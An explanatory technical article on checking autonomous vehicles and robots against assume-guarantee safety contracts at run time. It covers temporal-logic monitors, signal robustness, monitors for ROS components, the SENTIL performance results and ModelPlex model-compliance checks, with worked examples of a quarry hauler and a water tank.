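# Checking autonomous systems against declared safety contracts at run time, and responding to deviations

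## What is a safety contract, and why check it while the system runs?

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, warehouse robot or pilotless aircraft, that chooses its own actions in the physical world for some period without human commands. A safety contract is a declared promise about such a machine, and it has two parts. The assumption describes the conditions the promise depends on, whether in the environment, the sensors or other components. The guarantee describes what the machine will do while those conditions hold. An example is "if the brakes work and nothing stands within 10 metres, the vehicle keeps to 20 km/h". Engineers can try to prove before release that a design fulfils its contract. They can also have a program check the machine against the contract while it runs, which they call runtime verification.

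A property is a precise statement that each run of the machine either satisfies or violates, such as "the speed never exceeds 20 km/h". Engineers often write properties in a temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "until". A formal model is a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, simple enough to search by computer or analyze with a theorem prover. A trace is the time-ordered record of observed states and events, such as speeds, positions and commands received. A monitor is a program that reads the trace and reports that the machine has satisfied the property, that it has violated it, or that the trace so far is not enough to decide.

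In road transport, part of the assumption is called the operational design domain, the set of declared conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a vehicle's makers mean it to work. The term also appears in law. In a 2026 amendment to its rules on automated driving, the European Commission describes automated valet parking as a parking feature that works within an operational design domain. A contract can be much more detailed, even limiting how many milliseconds a message may take.

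### From software routines to physical machines

Contracts of this kind began in software. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compared one part of a program calling another to a customer hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg, with no dimension over 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. The contract also limits what each side can demand, so the courier has no obligation to deliver a 10 kg parcel. In Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, the programmer writes the caller's duty as a precondition and the called routine's duty as a postcondition. A broken precondition is therefore a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine.

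Eiffel could check these conditions during execution, though Meyer regarded that mainly as a debugging aid. A violation raised an exception. The routine could then try another strategy, or restore its data to a consistent state and report failure to its caller.

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, extended the idea to components with continuous physical behaviour. They did so because carmakers and aircraft manufacturers were buying whole subsystems from suppliers and finding errors late, when the parts were put together. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) gives the same reason and adds that contracts also help between engineering groups inside one company.

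In the 2007 model a run is the complete history of every variable, and a component is simply the set of runs it can produce. Call that set M. Let A be the set of runs in which the assumption holds, and G the set in which the guarantee holds. The component satisfies the contract (A, G) when

M ∩ A ⊆ G

or in words, when every run that the component can produce, and in which the assumption holds, also fulfils the guarantee. A violation therefore needs a run in which the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. If the assumption fails, the run counts as compliant whatever the component does, exactly as with the courier and the heavy parcel.

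That is a problem for a machine in motion, because a software routine can decline a bad request but a loaded truck at 20 km/h cannot. Some contract-based design tools are stricter and treat an environment that breaks the assumption as an error too, because the component does not belong there. Another remedy is to write a second contract for when the first one lapses. Benveniste and colleagues give the example of a control unit and a separate monitoring unit, each of which can fail. One contract assumes a healthy control unit and guarantees the correct output. The other assumes a healthy monitoring unit and guarantees that the output never switches on while a certain input is off. Together, the two contracts assume only that the units do not both fail.

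### The contracts of a quarry vehicle

*Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, by Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, works through an example with real numbers. The paper is part of the guidance of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. The example is an electric quarry where driverless haulers carry material between zones for loading, transport, unloading and charging, on commands from a central site-management system. Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat first looked for hazards by asking how each operation could deviate from its intended course, and they traced the possible causes in fault trees. From the results they wrote one contract for travelling (assumption A1, guarantee G1) and another for loading and unloading (A2, G2).

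| Clause | Where it stands | What a breach means |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle travels safely at the defined limit of 20 km/h | Guarantee G1 | The vehicle has broken its promise, provided that all of A1 held |
| Obstacle detection, braking, steering and travel path show no deviation | Assumption A1 | A component has failed, and the promise of safe travel lapses |
| No obstacle and no curve within the 10-metre tracking range | Assumption A1 | The vehicle has met a situation that the travel contract leaves out |
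| Loading and unloading proceed safely | Guarantee G2 | The operation has failed although its conditions held |
| The vehicle keeps its correct position inside the defined boundary | Assumption A2 | The promise of safe loading lapses |
| Radio commands take at most 50 milliseconds | Assumption A2 | Commands are arriving too late for the promise to hold |
| Onboard commands take effect within 100 milliseconds | Assumption A2 | The vehicle is responding too slowly for the promise to hold |

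The delay clauses affect how far a vehicle travels before it responds to a command. At 20 km/h it covers about 5.6 metres every second, so it travels about 0.8 metres in the permitted 150 milliseconds before the brakes or the steering respond. If a radio command took half a second instead, the hauler would roll 3.3 metres. A stopping distance calculated from the figures in the contract would then be 2.5 metres too short, even if every brake worked perfectly.

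Assumption A1 includes staying inside the boundary, which one might expect among the guarantees because it is something the vehicle does. A1 also contains a clause, missing from the table, that the vehicle does not deviate from its speed limit. Under the 2007 definition, this makes the 20 km/h guarantee nearly empty, because a speeding hauler breaks the assumption and so cannot violate the contract. Ul Muram and colleagues use assumptions and guarantees somewhat differently. They check the assumption against data from the machine. Where it holds, they predict that the guarantee holds too and file the result as evidence in the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Putting everything that could go wrong into the assumption makes sense for that purpose, but the speed and boundary clauses belong in the guarantee if the contract is used to decide whether the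 vehicle or its surroundings are at fault.

The word "safely" is also a problem, because no sensor measures it. A monitor needs measurable conditions, more like the paper's conditions for the loading point, where only one hauler may be present and it must stand at 0 km/h.

The guidance applies the method to simulators of real Volvo construction machines. When a transmission or actuation delay broke A2, G2 no longer followed. The response was to re-evaluate the control actions, allow more time for slowing and stopping, and then revise the affected contract and the matching part of the safety case. The guidance reports no rates of missed or false alarms, so it demonstrates the procedure more than it tests how well the procedure works.

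### Why a proof before release is not enough

If engineers have already proved that the hauler's controller fulfils its contract, a monitor may seem redundant. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out exactly what is missing. They separate an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which holds of a model m and the data x that its designers used, from an operational guarantee G, which holds of a real system w in a real environment e. Writing u for all four together, they connect the two guarantees like this:

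(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". A proof establishes the first term. The second term, the assumption A, is a claim about how the model relates to the world, and it can become false when, for example, it starts to rain. A covers more than the assumption in a typical contract, because besides conditions on brakes and obstacles it includes the claim that the model describes the machine well enough.

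Researchers often leave such claims vague, even though a monitor cannot check a condition that nobody has written down. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, and extracted 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. The papers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated any about neural networks.

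Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between design-time models and the world the "reality gap". Some of it is deliberate, since a model that left nothing out would be too large to analyse. More of it appears later, when sensors degrade or someone moves a wall and a map built in advance goes out of date. Leucker, in a 2008 article for ERCIM News, wrote that the software platform can also make a verified program misbehave, through compiler bugs or mismatches in timing or memory behaviour.

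Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judged testing and simulation alone insufficient for autonomous robots because these robots depend so much on complex decision-making software. Even a crude simulation can expose many bugs, though. Luckcuck cites a study in which Sotiropoulos and colleagues could reproduce, in a crude simulation, all but one of 33 bugs that had occurred in a robot's field test. But reproducing a known bug is easier than finding it beforehand, and the study does not show how many of these bugs a simulation would have caught first.

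A proof covers every possible run of a model, while a run-time monitor covers only the current run but reads data from the actual machine. The two work well together. In a vehicle project that Luckcuck describes, engineers used a model checker, a program that searches all states of a model, to verify that the vehicle always keeps a safe distance from others. On the road, a monitor checks whether the surroundings still match the model. If another vehicle is closer than the model allows, the vehicle goes into a safe stop.

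Regulators are also starting to require evidence from operation. On 24 June 2026 a UN body adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), manufacturers will have to monitor their systems continuously and record data, as well as test them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, lists a safety case and a framework for monitoring and reporting after deployment. This kind of monitoring is broader than a program that checks a formula many times a second, but such a program could supply some of the data.

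### What an alarm does and does not settle

When a monitor raises an alarm, people tend to confuse three questions: whether the machine violated the property, whether the model still fits, and what the machine should do now.

Suppose a hauler travels at 15 km/h over wet gravel and its brakes slow it half as fast as the model predicts. It has broken no speed limit and hit nothing, but any proof about its stopping distance no longer applies, and a monitor that checks only speed will not detect the problem. Now suppose the hauler runs at 21 km/h along an empty, straight track, with brakes and tyres behaving exactly as modelled. It has broken the speed limit, and therefore the safety property, but slowing by 1 km/h may be enough.

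If engineers have proved a property for every run of a model and the real machine then violates that property, something in the machine, its code, its surroundings or its starting state must differ from the model. But a machine can depart from its model and stay safe for a while, which may leave time to act before any harm. Methods such as ModelPlex, which derives monitors from a proof about the model, check directly for a mismatch between the machine and its model.

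Neither answer identifies the cause. Leucker therefore separates monitoring from diagnosis and mitigation. The diagnosis layer collects the verdicts of several monitors and infers a smallest set of components whose failure would explain them. The mitigation layer attempts recovery. In his example, a program departs from a communication protocol because it uses an outdated version. The right repair is for its partner to switch to the old version too, which no one could work out from the violation alone.

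Contracts can help diagnose failures. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) starts from a broken guarantee of the whole system and uses a log to trace the failure back through the components' contracts to the component responsible. Checking every clause of every contract instead could turn up errors in the log that are unrelated to the failure under investigation. The case studies are inspired by vehicle behaviour in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars.

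### Monitoring and enforcement

A monitor observes the machine and may log a deviation or alert a person, but it does not change the machine's commands. Luckcuck suggests using monitoring in a scheme similar to a driving licence. Engineers would formalise the skills that a human must show in a driving test, check the car's software against them before release, and keep checking on the road. If the car stopped meeting the requirements, the authorities could revoke its "licence".

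Enforcement means changing, blocking or replacing the machine's commands so that it keeps meeting the contract. In Luckcuck's example, a person pushes a bicycle across the road, and a learned classifier may switch between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". An enforcing program could make the car slow and prepare to stop if the classifier has not settled on one label within a set time.

To block a command, the enforcing program must sit between the decision and the motors. ROSMonitoring, a tool for robots, enforces a formal specification by dropping messages that do not conform to it. Dropping a message is enough when the forbidden act is switching on a laser cutter, but a moving vehicle usually needs a replacement command. A simpler, verified controller, called a fallback controller, takes over and supplies it. Errors are also more serious when a program can intervene, because a false alarm can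 then brake a truck with another behind it instead of only wasting somebody's attention.

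## How does a written property become a working monitor?

Suppose a quarry hauler must not move until its brake check has finished. To turn this rule into a monitor, an engineer first identifies the yes-or-no facts the rule depends on, called atomic propositions. These are "moving" and "checked", and the trace lists which of them are true at each time step. The engineer then writes the rule as a formula, and a tool converts it into a program that reads the trace one step at a time.

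### Writing the rule as a formula

The usual starting point is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. LTL adds operators about time to the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then".

| Operator | Common signs | When it holds at a time step |
|---|---|---|
| next p | X, ○ | p holds at the following step |
| always p | G, □ | p holds now and at every later step |
| eventually p | F, ◇ | p holds now or at some later step |
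| p until q | U | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that |

The hauler's rule becomes

(not moving) until checked

The formula is slightly stricter than the English rule. "Until" requires the check to finish eventually, so a hauler that stands still forever with its check unfinished violates the formula, although most people would say it obeyed the rule. An engineer who wants to allow this case can add "or always not moving".

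### Kept, broken or undecided

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor only ever has a finite piece of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart dealt with this in *Monitoring of real-time properties* (2006) by giving the monitor three possible verdicts, and they set out the theory at length in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2007). Write u for the trace so far and φ for the formula. The verdict is

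- kept, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- broken, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- undecided, in all other cases.

A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report the hauler's rule as kept or broken before the hauler had done anything. Bauer and colleagues show this with a software rule of the same form, that a program must not start a new thread (a strand of work that runs in parallel) until it has finished initialising.

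The definition also requires the monitor to report a verdict at the first step where the outcome is certain. If the hauler moves before the check has finished, nothing it does later can undo the violation, so the monitor immediately reports "broken". The strict and mild versions of the rule produce the same verdicts on every finite trace because they differ only when the hauler waits forever.

Bauer and colleagues build the monitor in these steps:

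1. Take the formula and its negation.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that reads infinite traces and accepts those that pass through certain marked states infinitely often.
3. For every state of each machine, compute whether the machine could still accept some infinite trace from there.
4. Turn each machine into one for finite traces, which accepts whenever it is in a state that passed this test. The first machine now accepts u if some continuation satisfies the formula, and the second accepts u if some continuation violates it.
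5. Run the two side by side. If the first rejects u, the verdict is "broken". If the second rejects u, the verdict is "kept". If both accept, it is "undecided".
6. Merge equivalent states to get the smallest possible machine.

For the hauler, the result has three states, one per verdict, and amounts to this program:

```
verdict = undecided
for each step in the trace:
    if verdict is undecided:
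        if checked: verdict = kept
        else if moving: verdict = broken
    report verdict
```

Some formulas give much larger programs. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and for some formulas no deterministic machine does better. Bauer and colleagues avoid part of this growth by computing the combined states only when the trace reaches them.

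Another method needs no state machine. After each step, the program rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The hauler's formula stays the same while nothing happens, then becomes "true" if the check finishes or "false" if the hauler moves too early. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, used a computer proof assistant to prove that this rewriting is sound and complete for the three verdicts.

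Approximate verdicts take less computation than exact ones. According to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018), computing the exact verdict is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast for every formula, but a simpler set of rules takes only polynomial time. The simpler rules evaluate each part of a formula separately, so they do not recognise formulas that are true or false whatever happens. They can return "undecided" for "the hauler eventually stops, or it does not", although no trace could violate it.

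### Properties that no finite trace can settle

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, never be in the conference room while the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

The conference-room rule is a safety property. A finite trace can show that the robot broke it, but can't prove that the robot will always keep it, because the robot might still enter the room later. The break-room rule is a co-safety property, which a finite trace can prove satisfied as soon as the robot visits the room, but can't prove violated, however long the robot delays. No finite trace can prove or disprove the office rule, because the robot may stop after visiting both offices many times, or start after never visiting them and continue forever.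 *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often.

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no continuation of it will ever produce a verdict of "kept" or "broken", and they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly traces. Every safety and every co-safety property is monitorable, and so are some formulas that are neither. One of their examples is

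((p or q) until r) or always p

Here the monitor reports "kept" when r occurs, provided that p or q has held at every step before it, and "broken" if a step with none of the three comes first. But it reports "undecided" forever on both an endless run of p, which satisfies the formula, and an endless run of q, which violates it. Even an endless absence of alarms would therefore not prove that such a property holds.

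Under this definition, a long specification can also count as monitorable even when some of its clauses are not. If an engineer joins the office robot's duties with "and", the whole formula counts as monitorable because the robot could still break the conference-room rule at any time. Yet the monitor will never raise an alarm about a robot that has stopped visiting the offices. Testing each clause separately for monitorability is safer.

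Many requirements for robots take the form "Every request eventually gets an answer." A monitor can never report a violation of such a requirement, because the answer could still come later. In practice, adding a deadline fixes this. "Every request gets an answer within 2 seconds" is a safety property, so a monitor can report a violation as soon as 2 seconds pass without an answer.

### Adding time limits and measurements

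LTL treats time as a sequence of steps and handles only yes-or-no facts. Maler and Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 for quantities that vary continuously, such as voltage or distance. An STL formula can compare a measurement with a number, as in d ≥ 2, and it attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. For example, "Eventually[0, 0.5] p" means that p holds at some moment between now and half a second from now.

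The main example that Maler and Ničković give in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* is about a signal x that must settle after a disturbance. Its size must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger switches on, the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300:

always ( |x| < 6 and ( trigger switches on → eventually[0, 600] always[0, 300] |x| < 1 ) )

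The monitor may have to wait 900 time units after the trigger for a verdict, because the signal may settle at the last permitted moment and must then stay settled. This delay does not matter when an engineer checks a recording, but it is long for a machine that has to react.

Now take a mobile robot and the rule "within 0.5 s of coming closer than 3 m to a person, speed is at most 0.5 m/s". With d for distance and v for speed, a direct translation is

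always ( d falls below 3 → eventually[0, 0.5] v ≤ 0.5 )

Suppose the distance falls below 3 m at 2.0 seconds, and the speed, measured every tenth of a second from then on, is 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.45 m/s. The last value arrives at 2.5 seconds, just in time, so the robot has satisfied the formula for this approach. The formula then allows it to accelerate to 1.5 m/s at 2.6 seconds while still next to the person, which the rule's author surely did not intend.

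A better translation looks backwards. STL also has operators about the past, among them "historically", which means "at every moment in the given stretch of the past":

always ( historically[0, 0.5] d < 3 → v ≤ 0.5 )

In words, the speed must be at most 0.5 m/s whenever the distance has been under 3 m for the last half second. This version catches the acceleration at 2.6 seconds. It also needs no future readings, so the monitor can check the property as soon as each reading arrives.

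### Robustness: by how much does the formula hold?

Distances of 2.01 m and 20 m both satisfy "at least 2 m", but an engineer would want to tell them apart. The robustness of a formula on a trace is the margin by which the formula holds or fails, written as a positive number if it holds and a negative number if it fails. Donzé and Maler developed the idea for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010).

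The calculation starts with the comparisons, where the robustness of d ≥ 2 is d − 2 and that of v ≤ 0.5 is 0.5 − v. "Not" reverses the sign of a value. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

For "always at least 2 m away", suppose the robot measures distances of 5, 3.2, 2.4 and 1.9 m.

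| Reading | Distance (m) | Margin d − 2 (m) | Robustness of "always" so far (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The robustness of the whole trace is −0.1 m, so the robot came 10 cm too close. A three-valued monitor would report "undecided" three times and then "broken". The falling margin gives an earlier warning, and some controllers use robustness to choose a corrected command before the violation.

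For the speed rule, the robustness of the "eventually" part is the best value in the half second. A final speed of 0.45 m/s gives a robustness of 0.05 m/s, and 0.55 m/s would have given −0.05 m/s.

Since "always" takes only the smallest value, a robot that comes 10 cm too close for an instant gets the same score as one that stays that close for an hour. "And" also takes the smallest value, even when the values have different units. If a distance rule has a margin of 0.4 m and a speed rule a margin of 0.1 m/s, the combined robustness is 0.1, although the two margins can't be compared. Engineers have to scale such quantities before the combined number means much. A monitor can also miss a brief approach that happens between two readings.

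### Monitors for the parts of a robot

A robot's software usually consists of many programs, and a single formula for all of them is hard to write and harder to check. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) instead write a contract for each program and then combine the contracts. They work with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework in which programs called nodes exchange messages over channels called topics. A contract in their notation, the ROS Contract Language, lists a node's inputs and outputs, the topics that carry them, and the node's assumptions and guarantees.

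The paper's main example is a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 points in a nuclear waste store. The example reduces the rover's software to four nodes.

| Node | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | None | There is exactly one estimated position |
| Navigation | There is exactly one estimated position | The node reports arrival at a point exactly when the rover has orders to go there and the estimated position matches |
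| Radiation sensor | The reading is not negative | After an order to inspect, the node marks the point as inspected and labels the radiation green (below 120), orange (120 to below 250) or red (250 and above) |
| Agent, which makes the decisions | The label is green, orange or red | The rover inspects each point it reaches, then goes to the next one, or to the exit if none remains or the label is orange or red |

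The simplest rule for combining contracts covers two nodes in a row. If the guarantee of the first implies the assumption of the second, then

A₁ → eventually G₂

so whenever the first node's assumption holds, the second node's guarantee will hold at some later time. Other rules cover outputs that branch, inputs that join and loops. The agent receives messages from both navigation and the radiation sensor, so Luckcuck and colleagues had to show that the guarantees of those two nodes imply the agent's assumption. They do, because the sensor node can only produce the three labels. It follows that if the rover has exactly one estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative, the agent's guarantee will eventually hold.

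People still apply these rules by hand, and the properties they derive are only as strong as the contracts they start with. For a different rover, Luckcuck and colleagues could derive that it recharges fully when it needs to, but not that its battery never runs out. Engineers had established the stronger property with an earlier method, because it required them to state that property as a goal for the whole system and then show that the parts achieve it.

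A tool called Vanda turns the contracts into monitors. One of the agent's guarantees is "if the rover is at point i and has not inspected it, the command is to inspect i". Vanda replaces the "if" with an equivalent "or":

not at point i, or already inspected i, or the command is "inspect i"

The monitor tests this condition repeatedly as messages arrive. It runs as an additional ROS node that subscribes to the relevant topics and publishes an error message after a violation. A monitor can check only information that nodes publish. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore had to change the rover's software slightly, because the agent did not publish some information, such as its record of which point the rover had reached.

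Even a word as simple as "at" needs a numerical tolerance before a monitor can check whether a rover is at its goal. The researchers set theirs at 25 cm. In 47 simulated trips, the rover stopped an average of 21.4 cm from its goal, and they concluded that navigation meets its contract, although the worst trip ended 43 cm away.

Vanda monitors only guarantees. This saves work when one node feeds another, because the receiving node's assumption follows from the sending node's guarantee. It works less well at the edge of the system, where assumptions concern the physical world. If a sensor returned a negative radiation reading, a monitor might report that the node had failed its guarantee, even though the node would not have violated its contract as contracts are usually defined. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge this and propose monitors for environmental assumptions as future work.

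The contracts also guarantee a correct output "eventually", with no deadline. A node that stops answering therefore never breaks its contract within a finite trace. The researchers suggest replacing "eventually" with real time limits later in development.

The translation also needs checking. The contract allows a return to the exit after the last point, but the agent's monitor, as printed in the paper, omits this case and requires a next point as a condition for moving on. The timing tests did not reach this case because the rover met dangerous radiation at the seventh point and turned back.

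### What monitoring costs

Luckcuck and colleagues timed the rover's inspection with and without monitors, averaged over 30 runs, and found a negligible difference. Earlier tests of the same monitoring framework gave a similar result, as long as the monitors detected violations without enforcing the contract.

Continuous measurements at high rates are harder to monitor. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes an open-source monitor for STL and a probabilistic extension of it. To check the formula "always at least 2 m away during the last 10 seconds" at 85 readings a second, a naive program would search 850 readings for the minimum every time a new one arrived. SENTIL instead keeps a short list of the readings that could still become the minimum. When a new reading arrives, the program deletes every larger reading from the list, because the new one will stay in the window longer. It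 also deletes readings more than 10 seconds old, so the first entry on the list is always the minimum.

After the distances 5, 3.2, 2.4 and 1.9 m, the list contains only 1.9. If 2.6 m comes next, the list becomes 1.9 and 2.6, and 2.6 becomes the minimum once 1.9 leaves the window, unless a smaller reading has arrived by then. Each reading enters and leaves the list once, so the average work per reading stays the same however long the window is. Memory use depends on the window, not on the length of the drive. On a server, SENTIL evaluated a simple "always" formula over 100,000 readings in 8.1 milliseconds, while RTAMT, an established STL monitor, took 280.2 milliseconds.

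The probabilistic extension can express "the probability of no collision in the next 10 seconds is at least 0.99". SENTIL uses earlier calibration data to estimate how large the sensors' errors tend to be. For each new reading, it generates many possible true signals, computes the formula's robustness on each, and takes the share with positive robustness as the estimated probability. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of samples. Under the bound that Quansah and Bonnah use, about 18,450 samples are needed to be within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Accuracy also depends on the error model, and more samples do not correct for a wrong model.

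In a simulated 15-minute city drive, this detected a risk that the fixed limits missed. The car stayed within 0.3 m of its planned line, but at a crowded junction the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell to 0.94 because the pedestrians' movements were uncertain. The car slowed and left more room, and the estimate rose back above 0.99 within 1.8 seconds.

Quansah and Bonnah then ran the monitor in a real autonomous vehicle on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about $55. The monitor checked 60 formulas during a two-hour, 87 km drive on public roads. A new set of readings arrived 85 times a second, so it had 11.76 milliseconds to evaluate all 60 formulas before the next set.

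| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring cycles | 612,000 |
| Mean time per cycle | 9.57 ms |
| 99th percentile | 10.71 ms |
| Longest cycle | 11.09 ms |
| Time limit | 11.76 ms |
| Missed deadlines | 0 |
| Memory | 12.3 MB |
| Violations found | 23 |

The monitor kept up throughout, but with little time to spare. The program evaluates the formulas one after another, so if they all take about the same time, the slowest cycle had room for three more but not four. The paper overstates the gap to RTAMT, which it says exceeds the limit "by a factor of 47". Its figure for RTAMT is 47 milliseconds, or four times the limit, and the section it cites for that figure describes the simulated drive, where readings arrived 500 times a second.

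Three of the 23 violations occurred in dense merging traffic, when the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below its threshold. Quansah and Bonnah did not compare the 23 with an independent record of the drive, so the rates of false and missed alarms are unknown. The formulas in this test use structured variables such as distances and detected objects. Monitors that process camera images directly need far more computation and make errors of their own.

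## How can a monitor tell that the verified model no longer fits reality?

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) use the verified model to derive a monitor that checks whether the model still describes the machine. Monitors for rules about speed or distance do not check this. Mitsch and Platzer first published the method in 2014 and have applied it to models of cars, trains and robots, but they explain it with a water tank example that is simple enough to work through by hand.

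A controller measures the tank's water level x at least once every ε seconds and then sets the flow f. A positive flow fills the tank and a negative flow drains it. The tank overflows if the level rises above m. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate f until the next measurement, so the tank cannot overflow in the meantime if the controller obeys

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Suppose the capacity is 10, the level is 9.5 and a cycle lasts 1 second. The highest inflow allowed is then (10 − 9.5)/1 = 0.5. The model lets the controller choose any flow within the limits, so one proof covers every controller that stays within them, including complicated, unverified ones.

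### Why watching the water level is not enough

The simplest monitor would raise an alarm when the level passes 10, but by then the tank has already overflowed.

An invariant is a condition that engineers use to prove that a system stays safe however long it runs. It must hold at the start, every cycle must preserve it, and it must imply safety. For the tank, the invariant is that the level lies between 0 and 10. This is the same as the safety condition, so monitoring the invariant gives no earlier warning than monitoring the safety condition.

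In other systems the invariant is stricter than the safety condition. For a car approaching a wall, the invariant could be that the distance to the wall is at least the braking distance. A car that violates this invariant has not hit the wall yet, but full braking will no longer prevent the crash. The proof covers the controller only while the invariant holds, so an alarm raised when the invariant fails may come too late.

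Some deviations do not violate the invariant. Suppose the level is 5, the controller orders a flow of −0.5, and one second later the level is 5.4 instead of 4.5. Both levels are well within the limits, but the valves are clearly not doing what the controller ordered. Mitsch and Platzer point out that the invariant describes what stays true while the model runs, so it implies nothing about a machine that behaves differently from the model.

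A monitor can detect the jammed valve only by comparing two measurements and the command issued between them. It must check whether the verified model allows the observed step, a condition called model compliance.

### Turning the model into a check on each step

Mitsch and Platzer write their models in differential dynamic logic, a notation for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. Let α stand for one cycle of the tank, in which the controller chooses a permitted flow and the level then changes for at most ε seconds. α* stands for any number of cycles. The logic has two operators for the runs of such a program:

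- [α*] p means that p holds after every run.
- ⟨α*⟩ p means that p holds after at least one run.

The safety proof uses "every". Engineers carry it out with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof:

0 ≤ x ≤ m and ε > 0 → [α*] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)

The monitor uses "at least one". Let x, f and t be the level, the flow and the time on the controller's clock at the previous measurement, and let x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ be their values now. The observed step complies with the model if

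⟨α*⟩ (x = x⁺ and f = f⁺ and t = t⁺)

A step complies if at least one run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. If every step since the start complies, the steps together form a possible run of the model. The proof covers all such runs, so the tank is safe at this measurement.

Evaluating this formula directly would mean searching through possible flows and solving a differential equation in every cycle. ModelPlex does that work in advance, with the theorem prover KeYmaera X:

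1. Replace "any number of cycles" with a single cycle. This makes the check stricter, so it can't let an unsafe step through.
2. Translate each instruction of the model into logic. For example, "choose a flow" becomes "there is a flow f such that...".
3. Replace the differential equation with its solution, which for the tank is x + f·t.
4. Insert the observed flow and duration for the unknown ones, and eliminate any remaining "there is" and "for all".

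Only arithmetic remains:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺
x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

In the jammed-valve example, the second line predicts a level of 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. The sensor measures 5.4, so the monitor reports a deviation.

The procedure can also be seen as a proof attempt that is bound to fail. KeYmaera X tries to prove that every conceivable step complies with the model, and the conditions it can't prove become the monitor. At run time, the machine checks these conditions against real measurements, which completes the proof for the current run only. The preparation can be very slow because eliminating the quantifiers "there is" and "for all" can take time doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but checking the resulting arithmetic takes time proportional to its length.

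Deriving the conditions by proof also prevents mistakes that are easy to make by hand. For example, the model contains the instruction "set t to 0", but the clock has been running since that instruction, so the correct condition is that t⁺ lies between 0 and ε. An engineer writing the condition by hand might have the monitor check for t⁺ = 0 instead.

The equation for the new level is too strict for real sensors, since a reading of 4.51 instead of 4.5 would violate it. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add the expected errors to the model and prove the enlarged model safe. If the level sensor can be wrong by 0.1, the controller has to allow for a true level of 9.6 when the sensor reads 9.5, and the highest permitted inflow falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The monitor then accepts any step that errors within the stated limits could explain. This reduces needless alarms but restricts the controller more.

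The formulas grow quickly with the model. The check on the controller's commands has 12 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators for the tank, 78 for a cruise control and 163 for a system that adapts a car's speed to the limit. For that last system, the check on the complete model had 19,850 operators in an older version of the tool, and in 2016 the newer version could not yet derive it.

### Three monitors for one tank

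ModelPlex derives three monitors, which run at different moments or look for different problems.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks | Condition at level 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | After the controller has chosen a command, before the command reaches the valves | The model allows this command | Inflow at most 0.5 |
| Prediction monitor | At the same moment | The command stays safe for the whole cycle, even if the physics deviates from the model by a stated amount | Inflow at most 0.3, for a disturbance of up to 0.2 |
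| Model monitor | At the start of the next cycle | The model can explain the step since the last measurement | New level = 9.5 + flow × time |

A disturbance here is a flow that the controller did not order, for example through a leaking inlet valve. If it can add up to 0.2 per second, the level after one second is at most

9.5 + (f + 0.2) × 1

The worst-case level stays at or below 10 only if f is at most 0.3. A command of 0.6 fails the controller monitor. A command of 0.4 passes that monitor but fails the prediction monitor, because the level could reach 10.1. A command of 0.3 passes both, and in the worst case it fills the tank exactly.

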